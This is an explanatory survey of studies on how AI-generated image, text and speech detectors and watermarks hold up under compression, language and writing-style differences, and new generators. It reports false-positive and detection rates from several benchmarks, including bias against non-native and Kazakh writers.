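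Wang and colleagues then tested NPR on damaged copies, with its threshold fixed at 0.5. After JPEG compression at quality 65, the share of fakes it detected fell almost to zero in all six categories. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels caused a moderate loss, and a strong blur (σ = 3) made almost no difference. Blurring also removes fine detail, but it may preserve some regularity between neighbouring pixels because it treats every part of the image alike, whereas JPEG rounds each block differently.

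NPR may have done well on the originals partly because JPEG compression had already left traces in some of the real images. The generated images were PNG files, while some of the real ones, including the screenshots and commercial posters, were JPEGs. Wang and colleagues didn't re-encode the originals to test this.

A developer that tested a detector on files straight from its own generator could therefore get a high score and learn little about how well the detector works once those files have been uploaded. Evasion also requires no skill, because anyone who saves a picture as a medium-quality JPEG may defeat such a detector by accident.

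### Detectors that cope better

Some recent detectors lose much less. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents one called CuRe. Its developers blend real and generated images in random proportions and train a network to estimate the proportion, which gives the network more information than a yes-or-no label would. They then fit a simple classifier to the features that respond most to the proportion and least to the picture's subject.

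CuRe's developers compared it with four other detectors on 20 of AIGIBench's sets, changing one kind of processing at a time and keeping each detector's decision rule fixed. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of real images and the share of fakes that a detector labels correctly.

| Processing | CuRe | GAPL | DDA | UnivFD | DRCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (JPEG quality 100) | 92.8% | 91.3% | 85.0% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
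| JPEG quality 70 | 92.7% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 91.7% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| JPEG quality 30 | 90.4% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Half size | 92.2% | 92.7% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.1% |
| One and a half times the size | 92.9% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 90.4% | 84.5% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 63.9% |

CuRe and GAPL score almost the same on clean images, but at JPEG quality 30, CuRe loses about two points and GAPL loses almost 17. GAPL does slightly better on shrunken images and worse on enlarged ones, while DDA does the reverse, so a developer can't assume that resizing always has the same effect.

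CuRe's training may account for part of its advantage. The real training images were JPEG files, so the developers saved the generated ones as JPEGs too, which kept the network from using the file format as a clue. Their analysis suggests that a network easily learns to use this clue, because ordinary real-or-fake training made the network's features separate images by JPEG quality. But matching the formats can't fully explain the advantage, because the developers took the procedure from DDA, which lost more than 14 points between JPEG quality 100 and quality 30.

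These are the developers' own results, and balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a detector missed more fakes or flagged more real images. GAPL's 74.7 per cent could mean it flagged no real images and caught 49 per cent of the fakes, or it caught every fake and flagged 51 per cent of the real images. A company that restricts accounts could perhaps accept the first detector but not the second.

Images on the internet have usually been through several kinds of processing. On RealChain, a benchmark that includes images damaged in several steps, CuRe's balanced accuracy was 79.7 per cent and GAPL's was 62.8 per cent. On RRDataset, where some images were passed through online platforms or redigitised, CuRe scored 81.5 per cent and GAPL 75.1 per cent. Both benchmarks also use different generators from AIGIBench, so processing caused only part of the drop from the AIGIBench scores. CuRe did much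 better on AIGIBench's internet images, scoring 92.8 per cent on the social media set and 94.4 per cent on the art set. SAFE's results on the same sets in Li and colleagues' test correspond to 58 and 54 per cent, so the earlier failures don't show that detection after uploading is impossible.

For *DailyBench* (2026), which includes fakes from seven recent generators, Jiang, Tang and colleagues trained 14 detectors, including one of their own, on images from the recent generator Qwen-Image. They then compressed or blurred the test images. At JPEG quality 75, the median detector lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy. At quality 50, it lost about nine points, and DDA lost 27.

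Accuracy can also drop suddenly as compression increases. A detector called LTD was 92.8 per cent accurate on the original images, 93.4 per cent at quality 75 and 78.3 per cent at quality 50. A developer that stopped testing at quality 75 would have concluded that compression did not harm the detector.

NPR again lost far more accuracy to compression than to blurring. Its accuracy fell from 89.0 to 67.8 per cent at JPEG quality 50, but only to 87.5 per cent under the strongest blur. Another detector, B-Free, lost more to blurring. Its accuracy fell from 91.8 to 85.1 per cent at quality 50 and to 67.2 per cent under a blur with σ = 3. Jiang and colleagues' own detector had the highest accuracy in every test, with 88.7 per cent at quality 50. Their summary of these tests gives only overall accuracy, so it is again unclear whether the detectors mostly flagged real images or missed generated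 ones.

### When compression seems to help

In a few tests, compression has, strangely, made fakes easier to detect. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (June 2026) traced one such result to the file formats in the benchmark. They audited detectors that use existing networks unchanged, without training a classifier on real and fake images.

Zhou and Wang rebuilt two detectors of this kind. One follows AEROBLADE, a reconstruction method that compares an image with the copy that Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder produce. The other follows RIGID, which adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much a general-purpose vision network's description of the image changes, on the assumption that it changes less for real photographs. As a control, they added a crude detector that measures only how much an image resembles a collection of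 real photographs.

The test set had 800 real photographs and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. All the real photographs had started as JPEGs, and all the fakes were PNGs. The researchers measured AUROC on the original images and again after saving every image at JPEG quality 70 or 50. They also varied which network the AEROBLADE-style detector used to measure the difference between the two images (AlexNet or VGG-16) and whether the detector first resized the image or cropped it at its native size.

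| AEROBLADE-style variant | Original | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, native size | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16, resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, native size | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

The first row is weak evidence that compression helps, because saving everything at quality 50 compressed the fakes for the first time and the real photographs for at least the second. A photograph that has already lost its finest detail has less to lose, so the two groups changed by different amounts for a reason unrelated to AI.

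To control for this, Zhou and Wang first saved every image, real or fake, at quality 95 before applying the stronger compression. The AlexNet version's AUROC then rose by only 0.011, from 0.749 to 0.760, compared with 0.022 before. The VGG-16 version's AUROC still fell, from 0.835 to 0.775.

The remaining increase came from BigGAN, an older generator that produces small images. The AlexNet version's AUROC for BigGAN rose from 0.879 to 0.979. Each generator supplied the same number of fakes, so the overall AUROC is the average of the seven separate ones, and BigGAN alone raised it by about 0.014. This is more than the whole increase, so compression slightly lowered the average for the other six generators. Zhou and Wang attribute the BigGAN result to how its low-resolution, enlarged images interact with JPEG, and don't claim that it would occur with other generators.

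On images without the stronger compression, the control changed the overall AUROCs by no more than about 0.01. A benchmark with mismatched formats can therefore be accurate about how these detectors perform on clean images but misleading about how well they withstand compression. The control is imperfect because saving every image at quality 95 gives them all the same final step but doesn't remove the marks of earlier compression from the real photographs.

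Implementation choices affected detection more than compression did. Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 raised the AUROC by 0.085 on resized images. With VGG-16, resizing images instead of cropping them raised the AUROC from 0.528 to 0.911 for BigGAN but lowered it from 0.989 to 0.834 for Midjourney. Two research groups could therefore test different implementations of the same detector and reach opposite conclusions about which fakes it can find.

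Compression only slightly reduced the RIGID-style detector's AUROC, from 0.692 on the originals to 0.677 at quality 50. Its main weakness was the noise it adds to each image as part of its test. The method assumes that this noise changes the detector's representation of a real photograph less than that of a generated image. With noise of 0.05, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the opposite was true for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the AUROC for that generator was about 0.41, which is worse than guessing. It fell to 0.15 with noise of 0.3 and rose to 0.53 with noise of 0.01, though 0.53 is hard to distinguish from chance with only 100 fakes. The AUROC for BigGAN with noise of 0.01 was 0.967.

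Reversing the rule wouldn't solve the problem, because at a noise level of 0.05 the original rule is right for five of the seven generators. Averaging the two detectors' scores didn't help either, because one detector's scores were reversed for some of the fakes. Zhou and Wang recommend checking the score's direction for every generator family before setting a threshold. Their audit doesn't cover thresholds, so it gives no false positive or true positive rates. It also doesn't include blurring or real uploads.

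### When compression makes photographs look fake

Most of the errors so far were missed fakes, but a new kind of compression, JPEG AI, mainly causes false alarms. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, replaces the fixed wave patterns of ordinary JPEG with neural networks. One turns the image into a compact grid of numbers, and another rebuilds the image from that grid. This rebuilding step closely resembles the last step of many image generators.

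In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compressed thousands of photographs of faces and scenes with JPEG AI. The compressed photographs' frequency spectra showed the regularly spaced peaks also seen in generated images, though fainter. The JPEG AI standard fixes the decoder's design, so files from different manufacturers will probably have similar peaks.

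The researchers then ran nine detectors on real and generated images before and after compression, with the threshold fixed at zero. They left out image collections on which a detector already did badly. Compression strength is measured in bits per pixel. At 0.5 bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph takes up 0.75 megabytes. The medians in the table are those of the nine detectors' average results.

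| Bits per pixel | Median FPR | Lowest and highest FPR | Median share of fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 4% | 0–30% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 0–97% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 1–98% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 2–98% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 6–99% | 15% |
| 0.12 | 72% | 16–99% | 7% |

When genuine photographs were compressed to 0.5 bits per pixel, the median detector flagged 38 per cent of them as AI-generated. The compressed copies scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of visual similarity, so a person would see almost no difference from the originals.

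The detectors caught more fakes under strong compression because the scores of both real and generated images rose, so they also flagged more real photographs. Cannas and colleagues, who found this shift, suggest that the marks of compression overwrite those left by the generator.

Balanced accuracy can hide this. One of the nine detectors scored 72 per cent both on the original files and on files compressed to 0.5 bits per pixel, but its false positive rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent and the share of fakes it missed fell from 54 to 18 per cent. If 1 per cent of all images were AI-generated, about 13 per cent of its flags would be correct before compression and about 2 per cent afterwards.

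JPEG AI compression also made tools that mark altered regions within a photograph less accurate. They missed some pasted-in regions and marked some unaltered ones.

Ordinary JPEG pushed the detectors' scores roughly the other way, which fits the missed fakes in AIGIBench and *TextRich*. A single correction for all compressed images would therefore worsen either the false alarms or the missed fakes. Cannas and colleagues report early signs that training detectors on JPEG AI images reduces the false alarms. But if phones and cameras adopt the standard, the peaks will also appear in genuine photographs, and a detector that has learned to ignore them may have one fewer clue for spotting fakes.

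These false positives are dangerous for a safety policy because they would occur together. If a platform converted its users' photographs to JPEG AI, a detector with a carefully measured false positive rate could begin to wrongly flag many of the photographs on the same day, even though neither the detector nor the users' behavior had changed.

### Watermarks under the same treatment

Watermarks have an advantage here because their designers can build them to survive ordinary processing. Suppose a generator hides a secret 100-bit message in each image, and the detector flags any image in which at least 70 bits match. In an unmarked image, each bit matches by chance half the time, so the false positive rate is about 0.004 per cent. If compression flips each bit of a marked image with a probability of 20 per cent, 80 bits still match on average, and the detector catches more than 99 per cent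 of marked images. If that probability rises to 35 per cent, the detector catches only about 17 per cent.

The false positive rate doesn't change in either case, because compression scrambles the message in marked images but doesn't tend to write the secret message into unmarked ones. The calculation assumes that the developer chose the message at random and that bits match or flip independently.

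In *AI-generated Image Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared five forensic detectors and four watermarks on a benchmark called ImageDetectBench, which contains four collections of real and generated images. They used captions of the real images as prompts for the generated ones so that subject matter wouldn't reveal which were which. They applied eight kinds of ordinary processing: JPEG and HEIF compression, two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur or distortion, and changes to brightness and contrast.

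The watermark detectors consistently did better than the forensic detectors on both untouched and processed images. They were also much less sensitive to the kind of image, and the most robust watermark detector was about 100 times as fast as the most robust forensic one.

The detector for one of the watermarks, Smoothed StegaStamp, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, counts the wrong bits in every copy and uses the median count. There is a mathematical proof that no change to the image below a certain total size will alter the verdict. Heavy compression may exceed that limit, but a developer knows the limit in advance.

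The comparison favours watermarks in one respect, because every generated image in the watermark tests carried the right mark. On a social network, many fakes would carry no mark or another company's. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend watermarks only where both methods can be used. Their test predates detectors such as CuRe, so the gap after compression may now be smaller.

The condition holds when a developer checks its own model's output, so the watermark is the better choice there. For users' uploads, the developer may have to rely on a forensic detector, whose errors depend on how the file reached the developer.

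### Speech and video

Video is compressed in a similar way, but error rates measured on images can't be applied to it. Like JPEG, common video formats divide each frame into blocks and round the strength of the patterns in them, so they should weaken traces within a frame in much the same way. To save space, they also build most frames by copying and adjusting parts of other frames. This can smooth away flicker, and it can also add small jumps to genuine footage.

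Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and recording it again may hide the cloning better than a phone line or background noise does, because it adds the echo of a real room and the noise of a real microphone. A detector that looks for such signs of a physical recording would find them in the cloned voice too.

Some newer speech codecs may cause false alarms, as JPEG AI does with images. They use a neural network to rebuild the voice at the receiving end, and many speech generators do the same in their last step. A bank that screens calls for cloned voices would therefore need to test its detector on real customers' speech passed through each codec in use, and test again whenever a phone company introduces a new one.

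## How do language and writing style change the errors?

Language and style are part of the content itself, whereas compression affects a file after someone has made it, and the owner may still have the original. A detector that mistakes a person's ordinary prose for machine text once will probably do so again, so these errors fall repeatedly on the same people.

### Why predictable prose looks machine-made

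An ideal test of who wrote a text would compare two probabilities:

Λ = p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

Perplexity measures only the numerator of this fraction, as Smirnov (2026) points out in *Amplifying, Not Learning*. A language model assigns a high probability to "I am writing to apply for the position of", but people also write it often, so it is weak evidence of either origin, though a detector based on perplexity alone counts it as evidence of AI.

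Learners of a language tend to rely on a small stock of common words, which a model predicts easily, and this lowers the perplexity of their writing. Their mistakes raise it, because a misspelt or wrongly inflected word is improbable. A learner's writing can therefore have lower or higher perplexity than a native speaker's, depending on whether the simple vocabulary or the mistakes have the larger effect. Text in formulaic genres is also easy to predict. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study in which literature reviews drew many false positives, presumably because their style is conventional.

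Smirnov measured how often various scores rank a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 0.5 means no preference. The rate was 0.68 for perplexity and 0.91 for a score based on each word's rank among the model's predictions, but 0.45 for Binoculars and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT. The last two make comparisons with the model's own predictions, which partly restores the missing denominator.

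Trained classifiers don't calculate perplexity, but they can also mistake formal human writing for AI text. One that Smirnov tested flagged 70 per cent of formal student essays by native speakers at its default threshold. He argues that training on text labelled as human or AI mostly amplifies a representation of typical text that the network had already learned. In support, he reports that a simple classifier fitted to the network's features from before that training achieved an AUROC of 0.75 on text from unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.83 for the fully trained detector.

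Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, add another distortion. One built mostly from English text keeps common English words whole but may break a Kazakh word into several fragments. Suppose a model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 1,000. If every word is one token, the perplexity is 1,000. If every word is five tokens whose probabilities multiply to the same 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is the fifth root of 1,000, or about 4. The text is no easier to predict, but a detector using a threshold chosen for English would now classify it as machine-written. A model trained on little Kazakh will also predict it badly, which raises the perplexity, so the direction of the errors is hard to predict.

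### The TOEFL essays and what came after

The best-known evidence of bias comes from the first months after ChatGPT's release. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, taken from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 (98 per cent) by at least one. The 98 per cent figure is sometimes misreported as the error rate of a single detector.

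To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average share of essays flagged fell to 12 per cent. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays' vocabulary, the share rose from 5 to 57 per cent. Some of the new flags were arguably correct, since ChatGPT had rewritten those essays. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and that can't explain why fewer of them were flagged.

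The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because the writers differed in age, task and topic as well as first language. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

Newer detectors do better, but the evidence on whether the gap has closed is mixed. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported that its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of 16 systems in which essays by learners of English were still labeled as machine-written more often.

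Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the original essays from 2023. It flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is far below the earlier 61 per cent, but a 23-point gap would still be too large for a rule that suspends accounts. Plagramme's scores on these essays were almost unrelated to perplexity, so some other feature of the TOEFL essays must have caused the flags.

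The researchers mainly wanted to look for the same bias in Czech, and they didn't find it. The table gives the average log perplexity under a small Llama model and the false positive rates of Plagramme and a classifier they trained themselves. Plagramme scored at most 100 texts from each Czech group.

| Writers | Texts | Log perplexity | FPR, Plagramme | FPR, own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
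| Learners of Czech | 450 | 3.48 | 2% | 33% |
| Czech schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 1% | 38% |
| Proficient learners of Czech | 29 | 2.97 | 0% | 76% |
| Czech pupils aged 16–18 | 29 | 2.85 | 3.5% | 66% |
| TOEFL writers (English) | 91 | 2.50 | 23% | – |
| American eighth-graders (English) | 88 | 2.99 | 0% | – |

Learners' essays were more predictable than native speakers' in English but less predictable in Czech, probably because Czech has many more word endings to get wrong. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the language. The result makes a gap as large as the English one unlikely for Plagramme in Czech, but it can't rule out a small one. The detector flagged two of 100 learners' texts and one of 100 children's texts, and a clean result on 29 texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 10 per cent.

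Differences in formatting can easily make a classifier seem biased when it isn't. An early version of the researchers' own classifier flagged 48 per cent of the learners' texts but only 28 per cent of the children's. The children's texts turned out to contain non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character. After the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the classifier flagged 58 per cent of the children's texts.

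### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers can't rule out that topic, genre or formatting caused the difference. Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (August 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. It uses 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025. A native speaker edited each document for grammar, clarity and word choice while preserving its meaning. About half came from academic editing and more than a third from admissions editing.

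The two versions in each pair have the same author, content and topic, so a change in a detector's score must come from the editing. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The table shows some of the results for 2018–2022, when almost none of the documents could have contained AI text.

| Detector | FPR, original | FPR, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
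| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For every 1,000 documents, editing would add 64 false flags with Fast-DetectGPT and remove 91 with MAGE, a trained classifier. Elsewhere the paper gives MAGE's fall over the same years as 13.0 points instead of 9.1, so the direction of the effect is consistent but its size is uncertain. MAGE's average score fell more with heavier editing, by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. Yet the amount of editing explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in any detector's score changes, and only seven of the 13 detectors changed enough to matter in practice.

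The changes in the table mean more than the levels, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output to run from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them. Log-rank's 100 per cent partly reflects this rescaling. The study shows that detectors respond to the style of professional editing. It included no AI-written texts and no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure how much AI text the detectors catch or how differently they treat native and non-native writers. It also covers no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for Wordvice.

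Smirnov found a clearer effect by correcting only the grammar and leaving content and length almost unchanged. His detector's score for learners' essays rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Removing mistakes makes a text more predictable, while the richer vocabulary in Liang and colleagues' experiment made it less predictable. A professional editor removes mistakes and also enriches the vocabulary, which may be why detectors that respond to different features gave different results for edited text.

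### False accusations and misses in Kazakh

Commercial vendors concentrate on widely spoken languages. GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram don't list Kazakh among the languages they support, though one vendor that Kazakh universities use advertises false positives "reduced to 1%". In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) examined tools that an institution could download for free.

Ozaman's October 2026 study used 3,811 human passages from Wikipedia, news sites, other web pages, and student reports and essays, all online before ChatGPT's release. It also used 5,597 passages from nine generators, some wholly AI-generated and others mixed, polished or translated. He tested five public detectors trained on English text, likelihood methods with various scoring models, and two multilingual networks that he trained on Kazakh, one of them mDeBERTa. The last two columns of the table separate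 AI text by whether he used its generator in training.

| Detector | FPR | TPR, four generators used in training | TPR, four other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR (English) | 81.4% | 52.2% | 63.8% |
| Desklib (English) | 59.3% | 68.6% | 65.6% |
| Fakespot (English) | 25.5% | 35.2% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier (English) | 11.8% | 19.6% | 16.3% |
| HC3 (English) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars with Gemma models, threshold for 1% FPR | 0.8% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
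| mDeBERTa, default threshold | 7.6% | 100% | 94.8% |
| mDeBERTa, threshold for 1% FPR | 0.8% | 98.8% | 83.5% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than AI-generated ones, and HC3 never flagged anything. Desklib flagged 80 per cent of the student texts, compared with 48 per cent of the encyclopedia passages. If 5 per cent of submissions were AI-generated, honest writers would have written 93 per cent of the texts Fakespot flagged.

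Likelihood methods need a scoring model that handles the language well. Binoculars achieved an AUROC of 0.93 with a pair of Gemma models, 0.66 with Llama models and 0.51, no better than guessing, with Qwen models. mDeBERTa, at its stricter threshold, caught at least 97 per cent of the text from every international generator but only 47 per cent from KazLLM and 63 per cent from Sherkala, two models adapted for Kazakh. Both are small, and Ozaman ran them with different settings from the others, so their Kazakh training may not be the cause of the lower detection rates.

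Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the human passages after cleaning and judged only 33 to be valid; others were cut off, partly in Russian or read like machine translation. Even among the 33 valid passages, TMR wrongly flagged 28 and Fakespot nine. The flawed passages make the low false positive rates less certain for real student essays. The true positive rates may be too high because the human passages are excerpts from web pages, while the AI ones are complete compositions. A simple program using only 23 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, caught 79 per cent of the AI text from the four training generators.

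Ozaman's final detector flags a text if its score from either mDeBERTa or Binoculars exceeds that model's threshold. On the development data, it flagged 1.5 per cent of human passages and 89 per cent of AI text from familiar generators. He considers these figures less biased than his test results, because he had already seen the test results when he chose the combination.

### Eight languages under the same conditions

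Comparisons between languages are often unfair because the texts also differ in genre and generator. *CEAID* (2025) finds this problem in an earlier multilingual benchmark. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six genres and four generators for Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Its human texts all date from before 2022.

Wu and colleagues report F1, averaged over the human and AI classes. With training data from all eight languages, the average for four representative detectors was highest in Arabic, at 85.6 per cent, and lowest in Russian, at 80.5. English also scored about 80.5, so languages with complicated grammar were not consistently harder. mDeBERTa, which they also trained, exceeded 99 per cent in every language.

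The differences were larger in languages not used in a detector's development. Detectors' average F1 fell from 65–75 per cent in Indo-European languages to 40–55 per cent in Arabic or Chinese. mDeBERTa stayed above 95 per cent even in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but it was less robust when the researchers added a third category, human text that AI had polished, expanded or condensed. It then scored 76 per cent in languages not used in its development, and only 59 per cent with its threshold set for 1 per cent false positives.

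Like balanced accuracy, F1 does not show whether a lower score for Arabic means more false accusations or more missed AI text. A detector can also get a fairly good F1 score while catching very little AI text. Binoculars scored 60 per cent across the eight languages at the strict threshold. If half the test texts were AI-generated and the false positive rate was exactly 1 per cent, it caught only about 30 per cent of the AI-generated texts.

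### Translation, dialect and mixed languages

Machine translation can cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated. Ozaman had machines translate Russian web pages from before 2022 into Kazakh. At the strict threshold, mDeBERTa flagged 7.9 per cent of the translations, compared with 0.8 per cent of the passages originally written in Kazakh. His other trained network flagged 17 per cent of the translations. Someone who drafts in Russian and submits a machine translation is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who writes in Kazakh. Whether that flag is an error depends on whether the rule covers AI-generated wording or only AI-generated ideas.

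Translation also removes a text watermark, because it replaces the tokens, though the translating model may add a watermark of its own.

Dialect could change the errors in either direction. A likelihood method may classify text with non-standard spellings as human because those spellings are improbable. A classifier may instead learn to associate a dialect with human or AI text if the dialect appeared mostly in one of those two groups in its training data. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark of detector bias, compares African American English, Singaporean English and Standard American English. Its samples come from three separate collections, so differences in the results could also reflect topic or type of message. Testing paired versions of the same text, as in the editing study, would separate the effect of dialect from these other causes.

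Mixed languages and scripts cause errors too. Open Pangram's false positive rate was about six times as high on old web pages with a second language as on English-only ones. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one, and when Ozaman converted AI text to the new alphabet, mDeBERTa caught none of it at the strict threshold. Converting the text back to Cyrillic first raised the share caught to 99 per cent. Some Latin letters also look identical to Cyrillic ones, and replacing a tenth of the eligible letters in AI text with these lookalikes lowered the share that mDeBERTa caught from 99 to 63 per cent. Treating such letters as a sign of evasion would be unfair, because 6.7 per cent of the human test passages contained them.

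Changing the alphabet would also defeat a text watermark, because it changes every token. Ozaman's conversion to the Latin alphabet and back restored 96.1 per cent of words exactly. In SynthID-Text, each token's g-values depend on that token and the four before it. If each word were one token and conversion errors were independent, 0.961⁵, or about 82 per cent, of the g-values would survive the round trip, which is enough to detect the watermark in a long text but not in a short one.

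Watermarks have an advantage on false positives. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the bias against non-native writers doesn't affect them, because the test's assumption holds for any unmarked text. There is no reason to expect a learner's simple vocabulary to match a secret key. A developer should still check each key on human text in every language it serves, because the phrases a key favours will differ between languages.

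Language can also change how much AI text a watermark misses, because the watermark is weaker where the next token is more predictable. Suppose a 200-word text would reach a z of 3.1 if every word were one token. Now suppose the tokeniser splits each word into five fragments and the model has a real choice only at the first. The average excess in the g-values is a fifth as large, but there are five times as many tokens, so z falls by a factor of √5 to about 1.4. About 8 per cent of unmarked texts would reach that score by chance. A watermark could therefore falsely flag human writing at the same rate in English and Kazakh but miss far more AI-generated text in Kazakh.

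### Accents and unfamiliar languages in speech

Speech detectors can similarly mistake features of a language or accent for signs that a voice is synthetic. If the pretrained network behind a detector learned mostly from English speech, it may represent the tones of Mandarin or the clicks of Xhosa poorly. The detector could also learn to treat an accent as a sign of cloning if that accent was common among the cloned training voices but rare among the genuine ones.

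To measure how a detector performs on an unfamiliar language or accent, a tester should leave it out of training and report the false positive rate on genuine recordings of its speakers. The cloned recordings should copy the same speakers and use the same microphones and codecs, or the detector may respond to differences in speaker or equipment instead of to cloning. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 per cent for each of 20 accents, a tester would need about 300 speakers per accent, or 6,000 different speakers in total, and no false flags.

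### Would a separate threshold for each group help?

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false positive rates if the developer has enough human-written text from each group. The detector will then miss more AI text in groups whose own writing scores closer to it. In a hypothetical example, the scores for each type of text are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for native writers, 1 for non-native writers and 3 for AI text, regardless of who submits it.

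| Rule | FPR, native | FPR, non-native | TPR, AI text from native speakers | TPR, AI text from non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set on native writing | 1% | 9% | 75% | 75% |
| Separate thresholds | 1% | 1% | 75% | 37% |
| One stricter threshold for everyone | 0.04% | 1% | 37% | 37% |

Separate thresholds protect non-native writers but halve the share of AI text caught in their group. Flags on non-native writers also remain less reliable than flags on native writers. If 5 per cent of each group's texts are AI-generated, separate thresholds make 80 per cent of flags correct for native writers and 66 per cent for non-native writers. That 66 per cent is still well above the 30 per cent under a single threshold set on native writing.

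Resetting the threshold on Kazakh writing helped mDeBERTa but not the English-trained detectors. It cut mDeBERTa's false positive rate from 7.6 to 0.8 per cent and only slightly reduced the share of AI text it caught from familiar generators, though the share of KazLLM text it caught fell from 86 to 47 per cent. When Ozaman reset the English-trained detectors' thresholds in the same way, none caught more than 1.3 per cent of AI text. Their scores barely distinguished human from AI text in Kazakh, so changing the threshold couldn't fix them. Even mDeBERTa's new threshold was imprecise, because it was set on only 391 human passages. With a sample that small, a threshold meant to allow 1 per cent false positives could actually allow between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent.

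Smirnov doubts that a better detector would avoid this trade-off. When set to catch 90 per cent of AI text from unfamiliar generators, his detector also flagged 69 per cent of formal human writing from a different collection. Several other remedies, including retraining with a penalty for bias, either failed to reduce false positives or reduced detection. His results may not extend to the best commercial products, since Pangram and GPTZero made almost no errors of either kind in Epoch AI's test with simple prompts. But their vendors may have trained them on the generators used in that test, or on similar ones. If so, the test doesn't show whether a detector can be both fair and effective on text from an unfamiliar generator.

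A developer also has to know which group a writer belongs to. Thresholds for each language are practical because the language of a text is usually easy to identify, but a writer's first language is harder to identify. Guessing it from a name or location would be unreliable and intrusive, and guessing it from the prose would give plainly worded AI text the more lenient threshold meant for non-native speakers. Asking writers to declare it would encourage false claims, since anyone who used AI in the example above could halve their chance of being caught by claiming to be a non-native speaker.

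## Do detectors stay reliable as generators change and content is edited?

Vendors can train a detector only on generators that already exist, so every new generator produces content the detector was not trained on. Human writing changes too, partly in response to detectors. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas because detectors flagged a sample she wrote herself.

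### Image detectors and new generators

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 image detection methods as their developers had released them, or 23 detectors counting the different versions of some methods. They ran the detectors on 12 datasets with images from 291 generators and counted any image that scored above 0.5 as flagged.

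The best detector, Community-Forensics, averaged 78 per cent accuracy across the datasets (75 per cent in the paper's summary), and the worst, CNNSpot, averaged 37.5 per cent. A single detector's accuracy could vary even more between datasets. SAFE scored 99.8 per cent on one and 3.2 per cent on another.

Detector rankings also varied between datasets. Ren and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two datasets put the detectors in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. A developer that chose the top-ranked detector on one benchmark could therefore end up with a mediocre detector for its own images.

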